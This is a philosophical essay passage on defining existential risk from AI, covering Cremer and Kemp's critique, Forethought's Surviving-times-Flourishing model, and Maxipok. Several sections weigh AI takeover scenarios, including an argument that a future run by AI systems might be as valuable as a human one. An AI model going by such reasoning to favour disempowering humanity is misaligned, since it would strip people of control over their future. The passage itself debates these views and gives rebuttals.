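| Mediocre future | People survive, perhaps in comfort | Life never becomes much better | How good could the future have been, and is falling short of that a loss? |
| Elite rule | A small group uses AI to hold power over everyone else | Nobody can remove the group or its heirs | Is unaccountable rule wrong in itself, and how do the rulers treat people? |

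The row for a mediocre future is alarming almost entirely because of its moral column. Without the word "mediocre", the forecast in the factual columns is that people will survive, perhaps in comfort, and that things will stay roughly that good. By contrast, many people would find the factual description of elite rule alarming even without a moral judgment.

The phrase "by some amount" also requires a decision, like the choice between 50% and 90% in Greaves's definition. Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions don't specify how likely the loss must be to last or how probable the loss must be overall, so the answer depends on whether the person judging shares the author's assumptions.

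### The objection to defining risk by lost value

Cremer and Kemp trace the contested values they find in the definition of existential risk to what they call the Techno-Utopian Approach, which combines three views that the field's best-known authors share to varying degrees. The first is transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, whether through altered bodies or digital minds. The second is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain, so that adding happy people makes the world better no matter who they are or when they live. The third is a strong form of longtermism, which holds that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or among the most, in important decisions today.

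Together these views lead to enormous numbers. Bostrom estimated that if our descendants spread through the local supercluster of galaxies and turned its matter into computers, they could run about $10^{38}$ conscious simulated beings per century. Suppose somebody could raise the chance of that future by one part in a billion billion. A total utilitarian who multiplies the two figures gets $10^{20}$ lives for a single century, about twelve billion times the number of people alive now, and would therefore rank that tiny increase above preventing any disaster from which humanity would recover.

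Of the three views, the utilitarian one that adding happy people is good matters most, although the idea of simulated minds attracts more ridicule. Someone who rejects transhumanism and assumes that people never leave Earth can still use a low estimate of $10^{16}$ future lives, which Cremer and Kemp also cite. That is more than a million times the present population. But someone who sees nothing good in adding happy people wouldn't assign astronomical value to those lives.

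Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people accept the full set of views. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was 30 to 33. These surveys are weak evidence about the general public, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism if asked.

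They also say that an unpopular view may still be true. Their objection has force because other people have to live with the consequences of such a view. On their reading, Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that humanity may need extreme surveillance and policing to prevent existential disasters, and an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Someone who cares above all about humanity's potential might accept that danger, while someone who cares above all about political freedom might think the system is as bad as the disasters it is meant to prevent. A definition that assumes one of them is right takes that decision away from the public.

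Cremer and Kemp think a vaguer definition doesn't solve this. Ord speaks of humanity's potential without saying what it consists of, and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. But people need some idea of their potential before they can tell what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp think Ord's book reveals his own idea of it anyway. The book dwells on space settlement, and it treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

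Cremer and Kemp propose that scientists study what might cause global catastrophes and human extinction, while philosophers and the public separately debate how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are good or bad. They suggest that this debate might begin by listing dystopias that most moral theories would reject, since people should find it easier to agree on those than on humanity's potential.

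### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the field reply that much weaker assumptions support the same conclusion. Someone could have no interest in posthumans or space, want eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and give future people only 1% of the weight of people alive today. With lifespans of 80 years, that future contains 1,250 populations of eight billion, or 10 trillion people. At 1% weight, they count as much as 100 billion people alive today, over twelve times the present population. This person would have strong reasons to prevent extinction without fully holding any of the three techno-utopian views.

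The reply works for extinction, and probably for a cruel and lasting dictatorship, under which those 10 trillion people would live badly. It doesn't work for the mediocre future, because eight billion contented people living on Earth for 100,000 years is what this person wants, and Bostrom's definitions can class that as an existential catastrophe. So anyone who uses modest values to defend the field against Cremer and Kemp has to either give up the most contested part of the broad case or defend it separately with less modest values.

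Another reply is that some of the criticized passages are conditional. For example, when Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be the top priority, he was describing what follows for standard utilitarians. This reply is fair to Bostrom, but Cremer and Kemp are worried about people who adopt the definition without the condition, and someone reading a summary or a policy report may never see the condition.

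In their example of life without agriculture, people would also lack modern medicine. Nearly half of all children died young in societies without it, and one needn't care about galaxies to think that making this permanent would be a catastrophe. Someone who cares about lost potential and someone who cares about living children would both want to prevent the collapse, so the argument about definitions doesn't affect whether to prevent it.

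The proposal to separate science from ethics is useful for estimating probabilities, but less useful for making a case for AI risk, which is meant to persuade people to act. The claim that X has a 5% chance of happening supports no action without the further claim that X would be bad. If the moral debate starts from dystopias that most theories reject, permanent elite rule is an obvious candidate, so the proposal is a much stronger objection to including comfortable futures than to the broad case as a whole.

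### The narrow case has a moral premise too

The narrow case also needs moral assumptions, though people who make it sometimes write as if only their opponents needed them. Carlsmith's argument ends with the premise that disempowering humanity would be a catastrophe, and the moral assumptions behind that premise depend on what would follow. William MacAskill wrote in May 2026 that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there will be a long-term future at all. He expects that AI systems that disempowered humanity would almost always go on to settle space, and that the human species would usually survive.

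*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the EA Forum, develops the problem in its critique of an argument that goes roughly as follows. Losing the whole future would be vastly worse than reaching it a few decades late, so even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long delay. Slowing AI down gives people time to make it safe, which reduces existential risk. Therefore people should slow AI down.

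The post argues that this reasoning is sound for a giant asteroid, because a large enough impact would leave no civilisation behind. But an AI takeover would leave a civilisation, perhaps a thriving one, run by AI systems. Concluding that nearly all value would be lost therefore requires the further judgment that a future run by AI systems would be worth much less than one run by humans. The post suggests that people who leave this judgment unstated may be relying on a preference for their own species. It does not claim that killing everyone would be acceptable. Human extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but that is a separate concern that doesn't depend on the astronomical future.

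The missing premise could be that AI systems have no experiences, so nothing could be good for anyone in their civilisation, or that humans are more likely than AI systems to use the future well. The post accepts that either premise would be enough, but complains that advocates of delay rarely argue for them. A commenter replied that equal value is itself a very strong claim, and that calling doubters speciesist doesn't shift the burden of proof. Another said that AI systems would probably not care about the things humans care about, so the universe would be worse by human standards. The author asked whose standards those were, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds.

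That substitution proves less than it seems to, because North Americans share pain, affection and much else with everyone they might disagree with, whereas an AI system trained towards some unintended goal might share none of it. The author also says that without evidence one should suspend judgment about which civilisation would be better. But even someone who does so, and has no attachment to the species, has a reason to avoid takeover. Humans who stay in control can still hand the future to AI successors later, if those turn out to deserve it, while humans who have lost control can't take it back. The same reason applies equally to value lock-in and elite rule, which also close off later choices.

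In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) considers AI systems that do not share human preferences from three perspectives: total utilitarianism combined with longtermism, a view that values the survival of the human species for its own sake, and a view concerned with people who exist now or soon will. Only someone who holds the second view would consider the loss of humanity a disaster no matter what replaces it. A commenter disputes the utilitarian part of the analysis, expecting almost all the value in the future to come from people or AI systems deliberately trying to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. If so, much of the disagreement is about the factual question of whether beings who try to do good on a large scale are more likely to appear when humans stay in charge.

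Neutrality between species has some surprising consequences. In comments on the paper by Greaves, Vasco Grilo (2024) considers an asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and supposes that it kills every human. He estimates that another intelligent, sentient species would evolve after an average of 132 million years. Earth has about a billion habitable years left, so the chance that none would appear in time is

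$$e^{-1000/132} \approx 0.05\%$$

Grilo concludes that human extinction from an asteroid impact would almost never be an existential catastrophe. The average rests mainly on the 66 million years since the last such impact, so it is unreliable. But the argument is hard to reject for someone who values intelligent life and not humans in particular. He makes an exception for a hostile AI, which would leave no successor species any control over the future.

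Some critics find this way of thinking alarming. In the AI Frontiers article *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks writes that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life originating on Earth, a category that included AI systems, and a separate term, "hx-risk", for human extinction. He says this played down how bad human extinction would be, and he objects that people can use the value-based definition of existential risk to do so. Cremer and Kemp criticize the same definition for counting too many futures as catastrophes.

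Bales offers a way to say what is bad about takeover without deciding what AI civilisations are worth. He points out a gap in the usual argument, which is that showing AI systems would gain great power does not show that humans would lose theirs. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build good lives, for instance by getting food and shelter or forming relationships. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity with no influence over the shape of civilisation. He mostly leaves open how bad each would be, and argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, which he regards as speculative.

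These distinctions separate people who reject the broad case on principle from those who have merely not thought about it. Under elite rule, most people are dominated and may be incapacitated, as they might be in an AI takeover. But humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because he counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. Someone who fears takeover because it would subject people to illegitimate power, or stop them living decent lives, has the same reason to fear elite rule. Only someone who cares about disenfranchisement, and is content for any human to decide, has a principled reason to include AI takeover and leave out elite rule. Few people who make the narrow case state that preference, and it would be hard to persuade a dictator's subjects to accept it.

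### The same outcomes under different moral views

The table below gives verdicts on the outcomes under total utilitarianism and two alternatives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person, so nobody loses anything by never being born. On a rights-based or democratic view, some ways of treating or ruling people are wrong even when the results are good. Each view has many versions, and the table includes only the most natural verdict.

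| Outcome | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting | Rights-based or democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Catastrophic, unless AI systems or other minds go on to live well in great numbers | Terrible for everyone alive, with no further loss for people never born | Wrong if anyone kills people or imposes the risk on them without consent |
| AI takeover with survivors | Depends on how much good the AI systems create | Depends on how the survivors live | Wrong, even if the AI systems treat people kindly |
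| Value lock-in | Catastrophic if the values waste most of what is possible, and excellent if they are the right ones | Bad for living people who suffer under it | Wrong if some people impose it on others, or on later generations who can't change it |
| Mediocre future | Catastrophic if a far better future was possible | Little or nothing to regret if people live well | No complaint if people chose it freely |
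| Elite rule | Depends on what the rulers do with the future | Bad if the rulers treat living people badly | Wrong, even if the rulers are generous |

Extinction caused by AI is the only outcome that all three condemn with few conditions, though for different reasons. This agreement does not imply that they all support the same policy. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could probably also transform medicine, so people alive today have something to lose from delay.

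The same factual estimates can support different recommendations under different moral views. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting ten years would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%. That would save an expected 160 million of the eight billion people now alive. But about 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die during the wait. If AI-driven medicine would have prevented more than about 27% of those deaths, delay would lose more lives among people now alive than it saves. If we also count the 10 trillion future people from the earlier example at full weight, the two-point cut in risk saves another 200 billion expected lives, and delay is far better unless AI successors would have lived equally good lives in equal numbers.

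The person-affecting view gives a weaker objection to value lock-in than many people would expect. As the example of the stranger crossing the road suggests, people born under a regime that has run the world for centuries would not have existed without it. On a strict version of the view, the regime therefore can't have made them worse off, provided that their lives are worth living. Its duration, which alarms longtermists most, then adds little to the case against it. Most people would probably take this as a reason to doubt the strict version.

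Elite rule is easier to condemn than value lock-in, because the objection requires no view about how good the future could be. It is enough to believe that nobody should hold power over everyone else if they cannot remove that person. A total utilitarian must also predict that elite rule would make the future worse, since a wise elite might in principle produce a better future than quarrelling democracies would. So total utilitarianism, the moral tradition behind the broad definition of existential risk, condemns elite rule more conditionally than ordinary democratic opinion does.

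But the democratic objection alone doesn't make elite rule an existential risk, since Bostrom's ten-year Reich would also violate its subjects' rights without being an existential catastrophe. To treat permanent elite rule as comparable to extinction, a speaker also has to claim that the wrong grows with the number of people who suffer it and how long it lasts. This claim relies on concern for future people, but only for people like the many alive today, living under a kind of government that history makes easy to imagine. An audience may agree that elite rule is wrong but reject the claim about scale, so the speaker should not present agreement on the first as agreement on the second.

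A mediocre future offers no such starting point, because the only loss is of better lives that nobody ever lived. The arguments for calling that a catastrophe may be good, but they rest on something close to the claim that Cremer and Kemp say most people don't share. Some mediocre futures would have victims, though. If the comfortable society depends on vast numbers of conscious machines that suffer, people of many moral views could object on the machines' behalf. They could also object if a few companies shape everyone's choices so that nobody seeks anything better, but that complaint is about the companies and belongs with elite rule.

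### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public for their judgments about human extinction. MatthewJBar, an online writer on longtermism, quotes their finding that, when asked in the plainest way, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Extinction would be uniquely bad in this sense if a disaster that kills everyone were far worse than one that kills nearly everyone, because it also ends humanity's future. MatthewJBar takes the result as evidence that most people aren't longtermists, and adds that explicit support for longtermism is a minority position among moral philosophers too.

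Cremer and Kemp describe the same study more cautiously. They report that lay opinion overlaps with specialists' arguments in some contexts, and that the overlap depends heavily on how the survey frames the question. They also summarise separate work by Caviola and colleagues as finding that people's support for adding future people to the world varies with the context.

These descriptions are consistent if many people have no settled opinion about lost future generations and form one when a question raises the subject. If so, we can't conclude from the surveys that the public either accepts or rejects the longtermist premise. Cremer and Kemp want more surveys, along with deliberation in which people have time to hear arguments and answer them.

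The finding is awkward for the narrow case because its advocates often appeal to extinction as the one outcome whose badness needs no explanation. Most people surely agree that extinction would be terrible, but someone who thinks of it mainly as eight billion deaths need not agree that it is thousands of times worse than a war that kills seven billion. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of people from being born. Someone who shares her view might fully support a warning about extinction and still reject the reasoning that ranks it above every other disaster.

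## Estimating how much value is at stake

Defenders of the broad case say that non-takeover outcomes account for most of what humanity stands to lose. That claim needs numbers, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about whether it would be ten times or ten thousand times worse than permanent rule by a dictator. The fullest attempt to supply them is *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse both work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their model has only two variables, and much of the dispute is about which futures belong under which variable.

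### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essays, derives the model from the ordinary definition of expected value. Value here means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Total extinction of that life is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, so the chance of doing at least that well is one in ten thousand.

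Let $s$ mean that nothing happens this century to all but guarantee a future worth nearly nothing. Then

$$E[V] = P(s)\,E[V\mid s] + P(\text{not }s)\,E[V\mid \text{not }s]$$

The last term is close to zero, because the futures in it are worth nearly nothing by definition. A civilisation that gets through this century could still wreck itself in a later one, so Forethought splits the remaining term again, according to whether civilisation lasts for something like the next billion years. Longtermists think almost all value lies in the distant future, so they can ignore the futures that end early. That leaves the probability of surviving this century, multiplied by the probability of surviving the later ones, multiplied by the value of a future in which both happen. Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the probability of surviving later centuries. It then scales every option equally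 and drops out of any comparison between them, which leaves

$$\text{expected value} \approx S \times F$$

S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does. Anyone who thinks present choices also affect survival in later centuries, perhaps by building institutions that handle dangerous technology well, would need a third variable.

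### When Flourishing is the larger problem

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk of a near-total loss would raise S to 100% and expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation reached the best feasible future would raise F to 100% and expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, the shortfall in Flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not Surviving, and raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating that risk.

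The general condition is simple:

$$\text{gain from ending non-survival} = (1-S)F = F - SF$$

$$\text{gain from ending non-flourishing} = S(1-F) = S - SF$$

Both gains have the same $SF$ subtracted, so non-flourishing is the larger problem exactly when S is greater than F. The same condition holds for small improvements, because raising F by one point adds S/100 of a point to expected value, while raising S by one point adds F/100. With S at 80 and F at 10, a point of F adds eight times as much as a point of S.

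| S | F | Expected value now | Gain from ending non-survival | Gain from ending non-flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 8 points |

Forethought uses the figures in the second and third rows in its own estimates, and guesses that non-flourishing is on the order of 100 times as large a problem as non-survival. The last two rows represent views Forethought would disagree with. Someone who thinks AI takeover is nearly certain and would lead to a nearly worthless future might put S at 5%. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous society is about as good as things can get might put F at 90%. Both should regard non-survival as the larger problem.

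A further argument favours Flourishing even more, and it concerns which worlds need saving. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and F at 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and F at 1%. On average, then, the risk is 20% and F is 10%. But if somebody's work really did prevent a catastrophe, the world was probably the badly run one, with a probability of

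$$\frac{0.38}{0.38+0.02} = 95\%$$

F is therefore only about 1.9% in the rescued world, so each point added to S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. On these figures, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.38 points of expected value instead of 2.

Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could also run the other way. If each unit of computing power can yield far more intelligence than it does now, AI takeover becomes more likely because progress comes faster, but the future could also hold more value because the same computers could support more of whatever is good. Forethought thinks the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, but calls the matter debatable.

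### Which variable a dictatorship belongs to

S covers any near-total loss of value, whether or not it comes from extinction or takeover. Forethought counts a future as a near-total loss only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship falls under S if it leaves less value than that, and under F if it leaves more. The same test applies to an AI takeover. Almost anyone would place a comfortable but mediocre future under F.

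Forethought's model sets its threshold in a different place from Greaves's formula, which measures how much of the expected value an event destroys. Suppose a dictatorship leaves humanity with 0.5% of the value of the best feasible future. If the expected value beforehand was 8%, the dictatorship has destroyed about 94% of it, so Greaves would call it an existential catastrophe whether she set the bar at 50% or 90%. Forethought's model counts the same dictatorship as survival with poor flourishing. Forethought's own work also varies on this. MacAskill lists reducing the risk of human concentration of power as work on Flourishing, while *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026) gives a permanent global totalitarian regime as an example of existential catastrophe.

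Reclassifying one outcome makes a large difference to the ratio. Suppose that 10 of MacAskill's 80 percentage points of survival are dictatorships of this kind. If they count as failures of Surviving, S falls to 70%. The remaining futures are better on average, so F rises to about 11.4%. Non-flourishing is then 18 times as large a problem as non-survival, down from 36 times, although the estimated probability and value of each future are unchanged.

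In the same example, elite rule accounts for little of the 72 points. If all of those dictatorships turned into average surviving futures, expected value would rise by about 1.1 points. That is roughly half the gain from ending non-survival, because the dictatorships are half as likely as the near-total losses and almost as bad. Nearly all the rest of the 72 points would have to come from turning ordinary surviving futures, including free and prosperous ones, into something close to the best that is feasible. Someone who quotes the 36-fold ratio to support work against elite rule is therefore relying on a number that mostly reflects the value lost to mediocre futures, the part of the broad case with the most contested moral premises.

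### Why Flourishing might be low

The claim that F is about 10% is stronger than it sounds because of how the essays measure value. A future is worth 10% if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. If F is 10%, then this gamble is as good as the prospect humanity would face if it were sure to avoid a near-total loss. Most people would instinctively reject that, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their position is not intuitively obvious.

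The argument has two stages. The essay *No Easy Eutopia* compares a great future to a small island that a ship is unlikely to reach by drifting. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended, nature has recovered and hardly any animal suffers, then lists ways this future could still be badly wrong. Its people might own vast numbers of digital minds whose lives could have been much better. They might fill the future with blissful but undeveloped lives when knowledge and friendship matter too, or put knowledge and friendship ahead of bliss when only happiness matters. They might never leave our solar system, or might give the resources of other star systems to whoever grabbed them first. They might not notice any of these mistakes.

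A simple model shows how one mistake could lose so much of the future's value. In the model, that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5% of a very good one. Similarly, chronic pain or severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going very well.

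The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With two factors instead of five, the average future would be worth about 26% of the one at the 99.9th percentile. If the five factors always rose and fell together, because a society wise enough to get one right tends to get the others right, the average would be about 17%. Nobody knows how many factors there are or how closely they are linked, so the model shows how F could be low but is weak evidence that it is.

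If value grows in proportion to the resources that civilisation uses well, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the feasible value, because roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best on that view, and "easygoing" if many are. A view on which value grows in proportion to resources is very fussy, because a future is close to the best only if nearly all the reachable resources go to nearly the best use.

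People can hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet people build plenty of aeroplanes. The second stage of the argument, in the essay *Convergence and Compromise*, is therefore about whether future people will aim at the best futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most will. People with different values agree today on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and they may stop agreeing once technology lets each group get exactly what it wants. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences both want a cure for malaria, but if they could design minds, they would design very different ones.

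Greater wealth may not help much either, because people may not turn to doing good once they run out of selfish things to buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence, since billionaires mostly reinvest, but it doesn't suggest that people put most of their money toward doing good as they get richer.

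Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people are unlikely to agree on what is good and act on it, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people will not want to act on it, or will avoid learning it. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. One reader replied that people who want to do whatever is good, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they pool their evidence. This would work only if many powerful people had that motive, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think few do. They put more hope in a future where some people hold the right values and bargain with everyone else for a share of the resources.

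MacAskill put F below 1% in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further work lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. If S is 80%, non-flourishing is 396 times as large a problem as non-survival when F is 1%, 76 times when F is 5%, and 36 times when F is 10%. S is much greater than F in each case, so non-flourishing remains the larger problem. But the exact ratio deserves little weight if one careful author can revise F by a factor of five or ten after reading more arguments.

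### If value has a ceiling

The most direct way to reject a low F is to argue that goodness levels off. On this view, the common-sense utopia already has most of the value a future could have, and adding another billion galaxies of happy people would improve the world only slightly. *Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that this fits common sense. Intuitively, it would not be worth trading a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future was.

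Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that most ways of putting a ceiling on value are still fussy. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, value rises almost in a straight line, so each extra galaxy adds about as much as the one before.

If the ceiling instead applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on whether good and bad things count separately or together. If they count separately, a civilisation spread over $10^{22}$ stars could lose more than half its value because it used one star system's worth of resources for something terrible. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the view is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. A universe in which good and bad exactly balance would be no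 better than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it nearly ideal.

These are real problems for ceilings, but a view without a ceiling has an implication that is just as hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that, on such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Since the intuition about utopia leads to odd results only in rare cases, while the alternative does so in the central case, an easygoing reader has no obvious reason to give the intuition up.

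Someone unsure which view is right could average them. The essay gives an example with equal confidence in three views, one without a ceiling and two with one. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of the other two, so the average is 0.53. If every surviving future were a common-sense utopia, F would be 53%, and with S at 80%, non-flourishing would be only 3.5 times as large a problem as non-survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this average is arbitrary because it assumes that all three views attach equal importance to the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. The methods they find more plausible give more influence to the view without a ceiling, which would lower F again.

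Two objections accept that F is low but dispute what follows from it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader who shares the fussy view points out that the essays also expect humanity to fall short of a near-best future, and asks why people shouldn't simply make society better at finding its way towards better conditions. That could bring large and reliable gains even if nobody ever gets near the best feasible future. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because MacAskill says he wants a society that can guide itself towards great futures, and thinks it would be a mistake to commit to one vision of them today.

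Another reader doubts that the future will be good on balance, which Forethought says the model assumes. If F were negative, raising S would make the expected future worse. Someone can conclude that F is negative if they think there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, because even a tiny chance of a vast and hellish future then outweighs everything else. Few people making a case for AI risk would accept that conclusion, but the argument for survival also depends on a judgment about F.

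Moorhouse also cautions that a future worth a thousandth of a percent of the best feasible one could be vastly better than the present world and full of joy, though the percentage may make it sound barren. Anyone who tells an audience that humanity is likely to lose 90% of its potential should probably explain that the remaining 10% might be wonderful.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people trying to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the model, this means raising S and leaving F alone. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule at length.

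The paper starts by separating two ways for an action to do good. Let $P_b$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if a person does nothing useful with their time or money, and $K_b$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Let $P_x$ and $K_x$ be the same quantities if the person takes action $x$. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action improves expected value by

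$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The $(P_x - P_b)K_b$ term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The rest is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the surviving future better. Suppose that without action the probability of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and the value of survival is 10%, and that a reform raises them to 85% and 11%. Its existential impact is 5% of 10%, or 0.5 points. Its trajectory impact is 85% of 1%, or 0.85 points. The total is 1.35 points, of which a follower of Maxipok would count only the 0.5 points of existential impact.

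If trajectory impact were always small, little would be lost by ignoring it. The paper therefore restates Maxipok as a testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact. For instance, an action achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. The main reason to believe this claim is an assumption the paper calls Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one worth very little and one worth a great deal, and that no action can move the future into the gap between them.

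Dichotomy and MacAskill's figures can give the future the same expected value but lead to opposite priorities. Suppose that 8% of futures are about as good as feasible and the other 92% are nearly worthless. The expected value is 8%, the same as with S at 80% and F at 10%. But every disappointing future now counts as a near-total loss, so S is 8% and F is 100%. Ending non-survival gains 92 points, while ending non-flourishing gains nothing. So the essays' overall pessimism isn't enough to show that non-flourishing is the larger problem. That conclusion also requires most of the disappointing futures to be worth more than almost nothing.

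The paper considers three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. Another is that value has a low ceiling that most surviving futures approach. The paper raises much the same difficulties about ceilings as Moorhouse and MacAskill do.

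The remaining defence is that the very best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than nearly any other likely use, so a future that doesn't pursue it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their life was at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound, and pleasure may do the same. The paper recommends remaining agnostic on this question.

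It also argues more generally that resources may end up divided. If groups devoted to the best use of resources controlled a quarter of the reachable galaxies and everyone else achieved little, the future would be worth about a quarter of the best feasible one. A slightly larger share for those groups would make the future slightly better, which Dichotomy rules out. One reader objected that this works for a handful of groups but not for millions, because the differences would then average out, all surviving futures would be worth about the same, and surviving until the division would matter most. That seems right, though if all the groups started with similar values, changing those values early would still change the average.

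### The weaker Dichotomy

In the most important reply to the paper, from an online discussion, a critic argues that it attacks a position Bostrom may never have held. Bostrom presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can give the wrong answer in some cases and still be worth following. The paper's example of a world government that reduces the risk of extinction but makes the future slightly worse is one such case. To give up Maxipok, people need a better rule. The critic finds the paper's demanding version of Maxipok easy to reject, and complains that the paper then recommends other priorities without showing that they would do more good. Another reader adds that governments may agree not to end the world long before they agree on which values should shape it.

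The same critic proposes a weaker Dichotomy, in which most events that might lock in a worse future than the best one available would leave a world less than 10% as good as it would have been without the lock-in. If so, most bad lock-ins would already count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would be trying to prevent them. There could be exceptions, such as a division of the universe in which half goes to people who use it well.

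This weaker claim would help a moderate version of the broad case. If it is true, a ruinous dictatorship or a disastrous set of locked-in values belongs in a case for AI risk under the definition the field has used since 2002, without a new category. Smaller permanent losses would stay out, as would mediocre futures that no particular event caused. Forethought would put many of the same lock-ins under Flourishing, because its model counts any future worth more than 0.1% of the best feasible one as survival. If the future without the lock-in would have been worth 10% of the best feasible one, a lock-in of this kind leaves less than 1%, which can still be above that threshold. So the two sides could agree about which outcomes to prevent but disagree about whether to call this reducing existential risk or improving the future.

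The remaining disagreement is about how many possible lock-ins are moderate. The critic gives no evidence that most would be ruinous, but says the idea feels intuitively right. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives no count either, only plausible examples of moderate lock-ins, such as the rights that societies grant to digital minds and the shares of space that different groups control. Both sides also assume that a lock-in would last, but some longtermists doubt that anything short of extinction would.

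### Two recent judgments

In May 2026 MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of the civilisation that began on Earth. He added that people often cannot predict whether such events will make the future better or worse. This lowers the second figure, though in his view not by enough to matter.

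The two figures measure different things. The one below 1% covers only the end of all spacefaring life from Earth. It excludes AI takeover, because he expects the AI systems to settle space afterwards. The figure above 50% includes takeover, as well as changes for the better. We can therefore learn little from comparing them about whether non-takeover outcomes matter more than takeover, which is the question for anyone choosing between the narrow and the broad case. The figure below 1% is also consistent with his putting S at 80%, because the 20% chance of not surviving in that sense includes takeovers that leave almost nothing of value.

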